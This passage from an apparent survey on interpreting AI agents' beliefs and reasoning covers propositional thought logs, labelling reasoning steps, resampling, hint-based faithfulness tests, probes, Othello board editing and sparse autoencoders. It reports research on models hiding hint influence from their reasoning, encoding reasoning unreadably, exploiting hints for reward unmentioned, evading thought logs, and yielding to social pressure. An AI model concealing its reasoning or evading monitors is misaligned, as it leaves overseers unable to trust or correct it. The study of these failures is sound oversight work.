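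On the day of the second payment, the bank had paid but the ledger was out of date. If V means "unpaid", the agent had a false belief. If V means "the ledger shows no payment", the belief was true and the agent's mistake was to rely on the ledger.

Information theories also disagree about which correlations count. Some use correlations in the environment where the system learned, which leave both meanings open here. Others use correlations in its current environment. If the company's ledger now runs a day late, V correlates better with the state of the ledger, which favours the second meaning.

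According to use theories, a state's meaning depends on the processing and behaviour it produces. The researchers could strengthen V and find that the agent pays invoices it would otherwise have skipped, then suppress V and find that it stops paying. This would be evidence that V affects payment. But V could be a desire to pay, the belief that a manager has approved the invoice, or, if the agent wants to clear its debts, the belief that the invoice is unpaid, since all of these would have the same effect.

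Further tests can narrow the options. If strengthening V also makes the agent include 4471 when someone asks how much the company owes, V is probably a belief about debt rather than a desire to pay. It also helps to combine evidence about information and use, and Chalmers notes that philosophers increasingly appeal to both. Information theories work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Use theories handle abstract ideas better but often leave the content indeterminate. V's correlation with unpaid invoices counts against interpreting it as "a manager has approved this", provided that managers approve paid and unpaid invoices equally often. The researchers would still have to test invoices for which the bank and the ledger disagree.

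Lewis asked which set of attitudes makes the best overall sense of a person. Two of his six principles conflict in the invoice agent's case. The principle of charity is to represent the person as believing what he ought to believe, given his evidence. The rationalization principle is that his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If the bank's confirmation was in the agent's prompt, charity supports the entry "believes that 4471 has been paid". But the agent had good reason to make the second payment only if it believed 4471 was unpaid or wanted to pay twice. Lewis requires the principles to hold only "for the most part, more or less", so an interpreter has to decide which one to relax.

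Another of his principles is that people's beliefs normally show in what they could be brought to say, unless they have a reason to deceive. This suggests asking the agent what it believes. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the probabilities stated by highly capable models were relatively good measures of the belief inferred from all their answers. Deception remains a problem, though, and Chalmers accepts that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade a thought log.

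*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract written in reply to Chalmers, argues that there may be no unique log to recover. It draws on W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, who held that several incompatible sets of attitudes can satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. The contents of a log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that philosophers must either find stricter constraints or give up interpretivism, the view that to have beliefs is to be interpretable as having them.

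This is a serious objection to the idea that a log uncovers one hidden list, but it is less of a problem for an operator. Lewis had already accepted that an attitude is indeterminate where the physical facts leave it open, and his physical facts include what Karl *would* do in situations that never arise. If two interpretations agree with all of those facts, they also agree about what the agent would do after any repair, so the operator can use either. The more common danger is that two interpretations fit every test run so far but differ on the next invoice.

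### Judging a method

Chalmers applies several criteria to existing methods for finding out what a network represents. One such method is causal tracing, which is used to locate a "fact" inside a network. In the best-known case, researchers gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it output "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, and restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought it back. Apart from the final step before the output, restoring certain activations in a middle layer had the largest effect. When the researchers adjusted that layer, the model's output placed the tower in Rome and even included advice to fly there to see it.

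This looks like finding a belief and changing it. The criteria show how far it falls short of a thought log:

- **Robustness.** A belief should show up however someone raises the subject. When researchers gave the edited model "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "The Eiffel Tower".
- **Openness to unforeseen propositions.** Causal tracing tests one fact at a time, and a person has to choose it beforehand. It can't reveal a belief that nobody suspected.
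- **Attitudes other than belief.** The method locates what researchers call knowledge or belief. Chalmers suggests extending it with sentences such as "My goal is that…", but nothing in the method as it stands detects goals.
- **Ground truth.** To check an interpretation, researchers need cases in which they already know the right answer. Causal tracing relies on well-known facts. For a company's invoices the facts are harder to establish, and for an agent's goals there may be no independent source at all.

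Other methods do better on some criteria and worse on others. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, usually need a labelled set of examples for each proposition. Methods that learn a network's features without labels aren't limited to propositions chosen in advance, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and can mention goals, but it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

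Belief detectors are hard to validate because researchers usually know whether a statement is true but not whether the network believes it. A detector trained on true and false statements may therefore be detecting something else that goes with truth. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that "true" and "widely believed by experts" would give nearly the same labels for most datasets. They also cite research on networks trained to play Othello, in which the results differ greatly depending on whether researchers describe the pieces as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. A log written in terms of black and white could therefore reflect the researchers' way of describing the board more than the network's.

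### Whether there are any attitudes to log

Some philosophers think that language models have no beliefs or goals, in which case a thought log would have nothing to record. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have no meaning by themselves, and that a speaker's intentions determine which of many possible meanings applies. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car if the speaker intends British English, and about footwear if the speaker intends Canadian English. They argue that language models learn from text alone, so they have no information about cars or footwear and can't form the intentions that would give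 their sentences a meaning.

The first half of this argument is quite persuasive when applied to people, but the second half fits current systems less well. Chalmers describes a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to both pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and text about it. The invoice agent reads a real ledger and its tool calls move real money, so its internal states carry information about invoices. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think models can't have the right attitudes because of how they process information. But propositional interpretability is partly meant to find out whether a model has intentions, so an argument can't settle that question by assuming it has none.

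Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining *generalized* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. His later term "quasi-belief" has a similar purpose. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing it, whether or not it has real beliefs.

Quasi-beliefs need not be mental states, so this also answers DeVita's complaint in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. But even a thermostat can have a quasi-belief, so we learn very little about a system from being told that it has one. Someone who reads that a colleague believes invoice 4471 is unpaid can predict what the colleague will say about it, how they will add up the company's debts, and what would change their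 mind. A log entry about a quasi-belief is useful only to the extent that readers can use it to make similar predictions correctly.

Other philosophers are willing to ascribe ordinary attitudes, such as belief, to models. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version of this view, in which a model's beliefs need not be equivalent to human ones, just as an animal's need not be. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations on several theories, but find the evidence about their dispositions to act inconclusive. This leaves goals less certain than beliefs, which is a problem for anyone supervising an agent.

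**Belief and desire may be the wrong categories.** Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that these are crude terms from everyday psychology. Chalmers agrees that researchers may need to refine them, but he thinks explanations of AI systems will always need something like models and goals.

As an example of a refinement that would matter, Friedman and Duede follow Bratman in distinguishing believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. The invoice agent might accept that a supplier's bank details are correct when paying £50, but check them before paying £50,000. An ordinary probe would find a similar state in both cases and label it "belief". To tell belief from acceptance, a researcher has to raise the stakes and see whether the agent's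 behaviour changes.

Friedman and Duede conclude that research should start by studying a model's behaviour in many contexts, varying its instructions, tools, prompt and earlier conversation. They don't reject the study of internal mechanisms, and the two approaches complement each other. Tests of behaviour can show which distinctions a log needs, and internal evidence can help identify which state was present on a particular run.

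Friedman and Duede's discussion of intentions shows how hard it is to interpret a mechanism by itself. Researchers found that a model writing a rhyming couplet can settle on "hat" as its last word while "cat" still influences what it writes. One philosopher took this as evidence that the model isn't committed to its plan the way people are. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a plan B in mind and choose a plan A that leaves it open.

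**Machine psychology may be unlike ours.** People reading a log written in human terms will tend to expect the system to think and act like a human, and they may be wrong. Chalmers answers that any system with beliefs and desires should at least tend to do what it believes will bring about what it desires, because this is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. That is a reasonable minimum, but people expect much more when they read that someone believes something.

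We expect basic beliefs to be hard to shake. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested this with five propositions, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, on eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then applied social pressure or general scepticism, without offering evidence about the proposition itself. For example, they got some models to agree that the user was a friend and that friends trust each other, and the models then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The newer models held out for longer and resisted some tactics that had worked on the older ones, but the researchers still found conversations in which models reversed or suspended these commitments.

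The study counted suspending judgement as giving in, and it looked for paths that worked without measuring how often they did. A model might also say Barcelona is the capital without any change in what it internally represents. Sokol and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack core beliefs altogether. But an operator who reads "believes that 4471 has been paid" should not assume that the belief would survive a persistent supplier's arguments.

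Chalmers responds to similar worries about unreliability by comparing models to people who half-believe something. He suggests that a model whose answer depends on the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. A log that records the time of each judgement can show these changes.

**Content may depend on the environment.** Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that its seas are filled with a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and their double there could be alike inside, yet "water" would refer to H₂O for one and XYZ for the other. Similarly, two companies might run identical copies of the invoice agent, each with its own invoice 4471. The copies' activations may match exactly while their beliefs are about different debts, so a thought log based only on activations could not tell those beliefs apart.

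One of Chalmers's solutions is to give the logging system facts about the environment, such as which company's ledger the agent is connected to. Another is to log only "narrow" content, which depends on internal states alone, so the entry would refer to "the invoice in the current task" instead of a particular debt. He also suggests using environmental facts where they are available and narrow descriptions where they are not. Supplying the environmental facts is fairly easy for the invoice agent, because a provenance record already shows which ledger and which invoice it read.

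## Labelling the steps of written reasoning

A language model's reasoning text looks rather like a ready-made thought log, but it is too long for an operator to read for every decision. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 answers to hard maths problems and found that the reasoning averaged 144 sentences. Researchers therefore label what each step does, such as planning, calculating or checking, so that they can search and count the labels.

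### From sentences to a graph

To label written reasoning, researchers first divide the text into steps. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, because a paragraph often mixes several steps and a single word is rarely a whole one. A labeller, usually another language model, then compares each step with written definitions of the labels and picks the label that fits.

The table labels a short solution to a Countdown puzzle with three published label sets. In Countdown, players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Here the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. Bogdan and colleagues have eight labels and give each sentence exactly one. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, look for four behaviours. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their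 Manifestation in LLMs*, have 28 "cognitive elements", of which the table lists only the most obvious.

| No. | Sentence | Bogdan and colleagues | Gandhi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. | Problem setup | None | Goal management |
| 2 | 32 is 8 × 4, so I have to make 8 from the other three numbers. | Plan generation | Backward chaining, subgoal setting | Backward chaining, decomposition |
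| 3 | 25 + 3 is 28, and 30 − 28 is 2. | Active computation | None | Forward chaining |
| 4 | That isn't 8, so I'll go back and subtract 25 from 30 instead. | Uncertainty management | Verification, backtracking | Verification, backtracking |
| 5 | 30 − 25 is 5, and 5 + 3 is 8. | Active computation | None | Forward chaining |
| 6 | Check: 8 × 4 is 32, and I've used each number once. | Self checking | Verification | Verification |
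| 7 | The answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. | Final answer | None | Integration |

Backward chaining, the method MYCIN uses, means working back from the goal, and forward chaining means working towards it from known facts. Backtracking means giving up an approach and returning to an earlier point. Sentence 4 both rejects a result and changes course, so a scheme that allows only one label per sentence can't record both.

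The last stage links the steps into a graph. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an "execute" link leads from a plan to the step that carries it out, and an "infer" link leads from a piece of reasoning to what follows from it. In the puzzle, an "execute" link would run from sentence 2 to sentence 3. An operator could use such a graph to find every calculation that the text presents as part of a mistaken plan.

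Li and colleagues link labelled passages by position instead. If at least 80 per cent of one passage lies inside another, the link is "contains". If two passages cover nearly the same text, it is "parallel", and otherwise it is "next". A "next" link between a calculation and a check therefore means only that the check comes afterwards, and it may be a check of something other than that calculation.

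People can apply definitions like these quite consistently. For *ReasoningFlow*, annotators independently labelled reasoning about 31 questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators disagreed most often about whether a step was reasoning or something else, which often led them to choose different links too. High agreement means that the definitions are clear, but two annotators can agree that sentence 6 is a check even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

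### Four behaviours and 28 elements

Gandhi and colleagues investigated why some models gain more than others from reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded correct answers. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown in the same way. Both started badly, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama only 30 per cent. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count the four behaviours in each model's reasoning, and the counts were much higher for Qwen. They do not report comparing these counts with a person's.

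A difference in counts could have many causes, so they changed the behaviours directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to 1,200 Countdown games in each of several styles, trained Llama on 1,000 solutions in one style, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. After training on examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. It did equally well when the example solutions were all wrong, as long as they contained the behaviours. Filler text of the same length left its score at 30 to 35 per cent.

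This is good evidence that examples of these behaviours help a model learn, but weaker evidence about what a label means in any one text. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of written checks would fall then, although the model was presumably still distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

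Gandhi and colleagues chose behaviours that are easy to spot. Li and colleagues drew theirs from cognitive science, so their list also includes ways of organising information, such as by cause or by time, and properties of a whole text, such as logical coherence. Both lists include verification, backtracking and backward chaining.

The dataset is also far larger, with about 192,000 reasoning texts from 18 models and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for present. Two people had scored a pilot set, which the researchers used to refine GPT-4.1's instructions. The researchers published an agreement score of 0.593, which they call moderate, but it comes from a separate survey of research papers, so it doesn't show how reliable the labels on reasoning texts are.

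The main finding is that models use nearly all the elements people use, but differently. On 30 problems both attempted, logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct attempts and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, after an adjustment for length. Models averaged 1.94 when they were right and about 1.77 when they were wrong. If the invoice agent gives a well-organised justification for paying invoice 4471 again, its organisation is almost no evidence that the decision was sound.

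Checks are more informative, as verification averaged 0.79 in models' correct texts and 0.21 in their incorrect ones. Some of this difference may come from the kind of problem, because models write far fewer checks on open-ended problems, where they can't recompute the answer.

Models also tend to start working out a solution immediately, whereas successful texts more often begin by picking out the relevant details. Li and colleagues turned the order found in successful texts into instructions. These raised the accuracy of the five strongest models they tested by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, but lowered that of the five weakest by 3.6 points across all problems. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for problems with no single right answer. The instructions could therefore have made answers more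 like the references without improving them.

### Labels that go beyond the text

A label like "planning" describes what a sentence appears to do, and a labeller can often choose it from the sentence's wording. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) lists typical openings such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in its description of one category. But a model can write "Wait, let me double-check" and then repeat its earlier conclusion without checking anything.

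Other labels make claims about how the model reached its answer. The label set in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) includes "post-hoc rationalization", for reasoning that "appears reverse-engineered from the answer". The labeller sees only the finished text, which can be the same whether the model settled on its answer early or worked it out. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, similarly describe frequent sharp changes of direction in activations as a "hesitation loop". The pattern helps to identify wrong answers, but calling it hesitation is an interpretation.

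*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) illustrates how hard it is to infer what a model knew from what it wrote. The paper examined answers in which people had confirmed an illogical step that the model did not acknowledge. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own 13 such answers in a separate chat, it flagged a step as clearly illogical in every one. The researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of such errors. However, Claude also flagged steps in 40 answers with no confirmed error of this kind, and recognising a mistake later doesn't show that the model recognised it while writing.

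Labels describe the text, so to support a claim about the process that produced an answer, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

### Replacing a step and resampling

Bogdan and colleagues did this with a version of Qwen-14B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They chose ten maths problems that the Qwen model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect answer to each.

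A simple test is to interrupt the model after each sentence, make it answer immediately, and see how the answers shift. By this measure, calculations matter most. But the test can miss the effect of a plan. Suppose the invoice agent writes, "I should check the ledger for an earlier payment." If it has to decide before it has looked, the sentence may not change its answer.

Resampling lets the plan play out. The researchers keep the text before sentence $S_i$ and generate 100 continuations that begin with $S_i$. They then generate 100 more in which the model writes a new sentence, $T_i$, in its place and carries on to an answer. Often $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, which makes for a poor test, so they use only continuations in which the two differ in meaning. An embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers that a program can compare, decides which ones differ. The importance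 of the sentence is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when $S_i$ stays, $A'$ is the answer when $T_i$ replaces it, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[\,p\,\|\,q\,] = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

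It is zero when the distributions are identical. For the invoice agent's sentence about checking the ledger, the results might be:

| Continuations | Pays | Doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 20 | 80 |
| Replaced by a sentence with a similar meaning | 10 | 40 |
| Replaced by a sentence with a different meaning | 40 | 10 |

The formula compares the bottom row with the top one:

$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.83$$

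If the researchers had included the middle row, the agent would have paid in 50 of the 100 replacement runs, and the score would have been 0.22. The sentence would have looked less important only because the model often writes something similar anyway.

In the experiment, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. This fits the results of the simpler test, because a calculation can be necessary for an answer and still follow almost automatically from an earlier plan.

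The same method can measure the effect of one sentence on another. Suppose "The ledger shows a payment on Monday" appears in 85 per cent of continuations when the agent has written that it should check, and in 15 per cent when it has written something else. As in the test of the stale note, the effect is the difference between the two rates, here 0.70. The links in a graph built from such scores are causal, unlike the "next" links of Li and colleagues.

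Bogdan and colleagues compared these scores with a test inside the network, which draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. They blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The two sets of scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 texts, but the average correlation was 0.20, so the methods agree only loosely about which sentences affect which.

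Resampling a text of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 continuations, which an operator might pay for after a serious incident but not for every invoice. Like removing one document from a prompt, resampling can also underrate a step that has a backup, such as a second check later in the text.

### Causes missing from the text

Resampling tests only the sentences that a text contains. If the invoice agent paid because of a line in the supplier's email but never mentioned the email, resampling would miss the real cause. To look for such omissions, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether it acknowledges the hint in its reasoning text.

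Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a well-known version of this experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The measure was

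$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Written hints influenced 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7 per cent of them acknowledged the hint. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. They also depended on the hint and on the method of judging. Young's alternative method searched for phrases that signal an acknowledgement and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

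| What the hint was | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question appear to contain the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

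The gap for the professor hint is probably large because the phrase search and Claude applied different standards for acknowledgement. A model might write, "The professor says B, but let me work it out," and then argue for B. The phrase search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor. Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which is harder but closer to what an operator wants to know.

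Small changes in method also affect the results. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. The test also counts every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint, so a model that switched for another reason would be wrongly marked down for not mentioning the hint. The rates are therefore best used to compare models and hints within one study, and they may not hold for models released later in 2026.

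The hint about an earlier conversation is perhaps the most relevant to agents because it resembles a note in the invoice agent's memory about what it decided last time. Claude judged that models acknowledged this hint the least.

It also matters whether the operator can see the reasoning text or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither the reasoning nor the answer in another 11.8 per cent. An operator who saw only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of cases.

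### Monitoring with an incomplete account

Written reasoning can help someone monitor an AI system even if it isn't a full account of how the system reached its decision. Young attributes this reply to Baker and colleagues, who distinguish between requiring the text to match the network's computation and the weaker requirement that it correlate with safety-relevant behaviour. If the invoice agent writes, "The email tells me to pay again, so I will," the operator has good reason to stop the payment, whether or not the sentence gives the whole cause. Researchers call this kind of usefulness monitorability.

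The reply is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing down its steps. A typical language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so a long enough calculation has to use the text as working memory. A model doesn't need that memory to adopt a hinted answer and can do so without writing down why, which makes hint experiments a hard case for monitoring. An agent that had to reconcile 300 invoices while hiding a false payment among them would probably have to write down more of its plan.

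Researchers can test whether a task is of this kind. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning texts short or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on Claude models' answers varied greatly between tasks. An operator could run the same tests on the invoice agent. If it makes the same decisions when its reasoning is cut off halfway, the second half wasn't necessary, and there is less reason to expect a hidden motive to show up there.

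Necessary steps may still be unreadable. Roger and Greenblatt, whom Young also cites, showed that models can encode reasoning in text in a form that people can't interpret. Training can also lead models to behave in ways they rarely mention. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. This doesn't refute the argument about necessary steps, because exploiting a hint doesn't require written steps, but a monitor is supposed to catch this kind of behaviour.

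Other results are more encouraging for monitors. Young reports that, in a study by Cornish and Rogers, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. Such written reasoning would be a fairly good source of warnings but would poorly explain why the model got something right.

A worrying sentence in the reasoning is therefore more useful to an operator than the absence of one. If the invoice agent's reasoning never mentions the supplier's email, the operator still has to rerun the decision without the email to check whether it affected the result.

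## Attaching human concepts to a network's internal activity

Information that a model leaves out of its reasoning text may still be present in its activations. The invoice agent might write nothing about an earlier payment even though its activations differ systematically between paid and unpaid invoices. To detect such a difference, researchers have to connect a human concept, such as "paid", to a pattern in the activation values.

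### Training a probe

Probes are the standard tool for attaching human concepts to a network's internal activity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that work on probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain.

To train a probe for "paid", researchers would collect a few thousand prompts about invoices and label each one as paid or unpaid. They would run the model on all of them and save the activation at one layer each time. Then they would fit a weight to every number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for paid invoices and low for unpaid ones. For a linear probe, the simplest kind, the result is

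$$\Pr(\text{paid} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. If activations had only three numbers, with $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (1.5, 0.5, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the weighted sum would be 2 and the probability 0.88. The model itself stays the same throughout. The researchers finish by testing the probe on prompts that they didn't use to fit it.

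High accuracy on that test shows that a probe can recover the payment status from the activation, but the network itself may not do so. A flexible probe, for instance, may compute the status itself. If the activation held the amount owed and the amount received, the probe could learn to compare them even if the network never did.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a check on probes that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They give every word a random label and train a second probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, this probe can succeed only by memorising them, and its accuracy serves as a baseline for the real probe. The baseline can come close to the real probe's accuracy. Voita and Titov found a layer at which probes scored 97.5 per cent on the real labels and 91.9 per cent on the random ones. A measure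 that also counts how hard the labels are to learn separated the two much better, at 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones.

The other problem is that later layers of the network may not use the pattern. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the activation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, where probes recovered little about the count, replacing them did change the answer, so an operator who relied on probes alone would have looked in the wrong layer.

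### Editing the board in Othello

Researchers can test whether a network uses a pattern by changing the pattern and watching the output. In the best-known case, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

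The network learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent after. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that opened on square C5, one of the four possible openings, did almost as well on sequences that weren't in its training data.

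The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 per cent on an untrained network, so it couldn't work out the board from just any trace of the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cautions that these more complex probes may have done some of the computing themselves.

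The editing experiment provides stronger evidence. Li and colleagues picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state, and let the network finish its computation. If the network used this information, its predictions should be legal on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, the average was 2.68. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

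*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because their labels recorded each disc's colour. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were 99.6 per cent accurate at the best layer, against 75 per cent with colour labels. The researchers could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer, with an error rate about as low as in the original experiment.

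Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, OthelloGPT sometimes had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one at which its whole internal board was correct. This became more common towards the end. The network may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal. Editing its internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it probably uses both the board and the shortcut. Later papers, such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), slightly oversimplify this by describing the network as updating its board and then using the board to predict moves.

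### Finding features and naming them

Probes need labels, whereas a sparse autoencoder searches for patterns without them. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $f_i$ is the strength of one feature, and each column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction, so $\hat{h}$ is a sum of a few directions in different amounts. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

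$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The reasoning is that a network represents many concepts but any one piece of text involves only a few, so a description that uses few features is more likely to match the concepts.

The features are numbered directions, and someone has to name them. OpenAI researchers automated this in 2023 for the individual units of GPT-2, and others have since applied the method to autoencoder features. They run the network on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate a feature most. A language model reads these passages and proposes a label, such as "late payments". Another model uses only the label to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. The label's score measures how closely these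 predictions match the real activations.

The score measures how well a label describes the text that activates a feature, not what the feature does. A feature labelled "late payments" might make the invoice agent pay sooner, make its emails more apologetic, or do nothing. The known problems that Barez and colleagues list also include duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that differ when researchers retrain the autoencoder from another random start. If the engineers retrain the autoencoder, they have to match the terms in their ontology to features again.

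In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to examine a successful probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how much the probe relied on them, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

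Removing features that ranked highly in both lists changed the model's answer in 13 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed it in 6 per cent, and removing random ones in 1 per cent. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12 per cent against 8.5. So most of what the probe used had little effect on the model's answers, though the probe-only features had some.

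In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times, but didn't make the model more honest. An operator who switched off the features that a deception probe relies on might just get a different pattern of wrong answers.

### Concept induction

A label written by a language model is ordinary English, so a program can't draw reliable inferences from it. Concept induction takes its labels from an ontology instead. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied it to an image classifier, using a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia.

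The classifier sorted photographs into types of scene, and the researchers wanted names for the 64 units in one of its last layers. For each unit, they proceeded as follows:

1. They put the images that strongly activated the unit in a positive set $P$ and those that activated it weakly or not at all in a negative set $N$. People had already listed the objects in each image, and the researchers linked these objects to classes in the hierarchy.
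2. A program searched for a class, or a combination of classes, that applied to the images in $P$ and not to those in $N$.
3. It scored each candidate $E$ by the share of images that $E$ put on the correct side:

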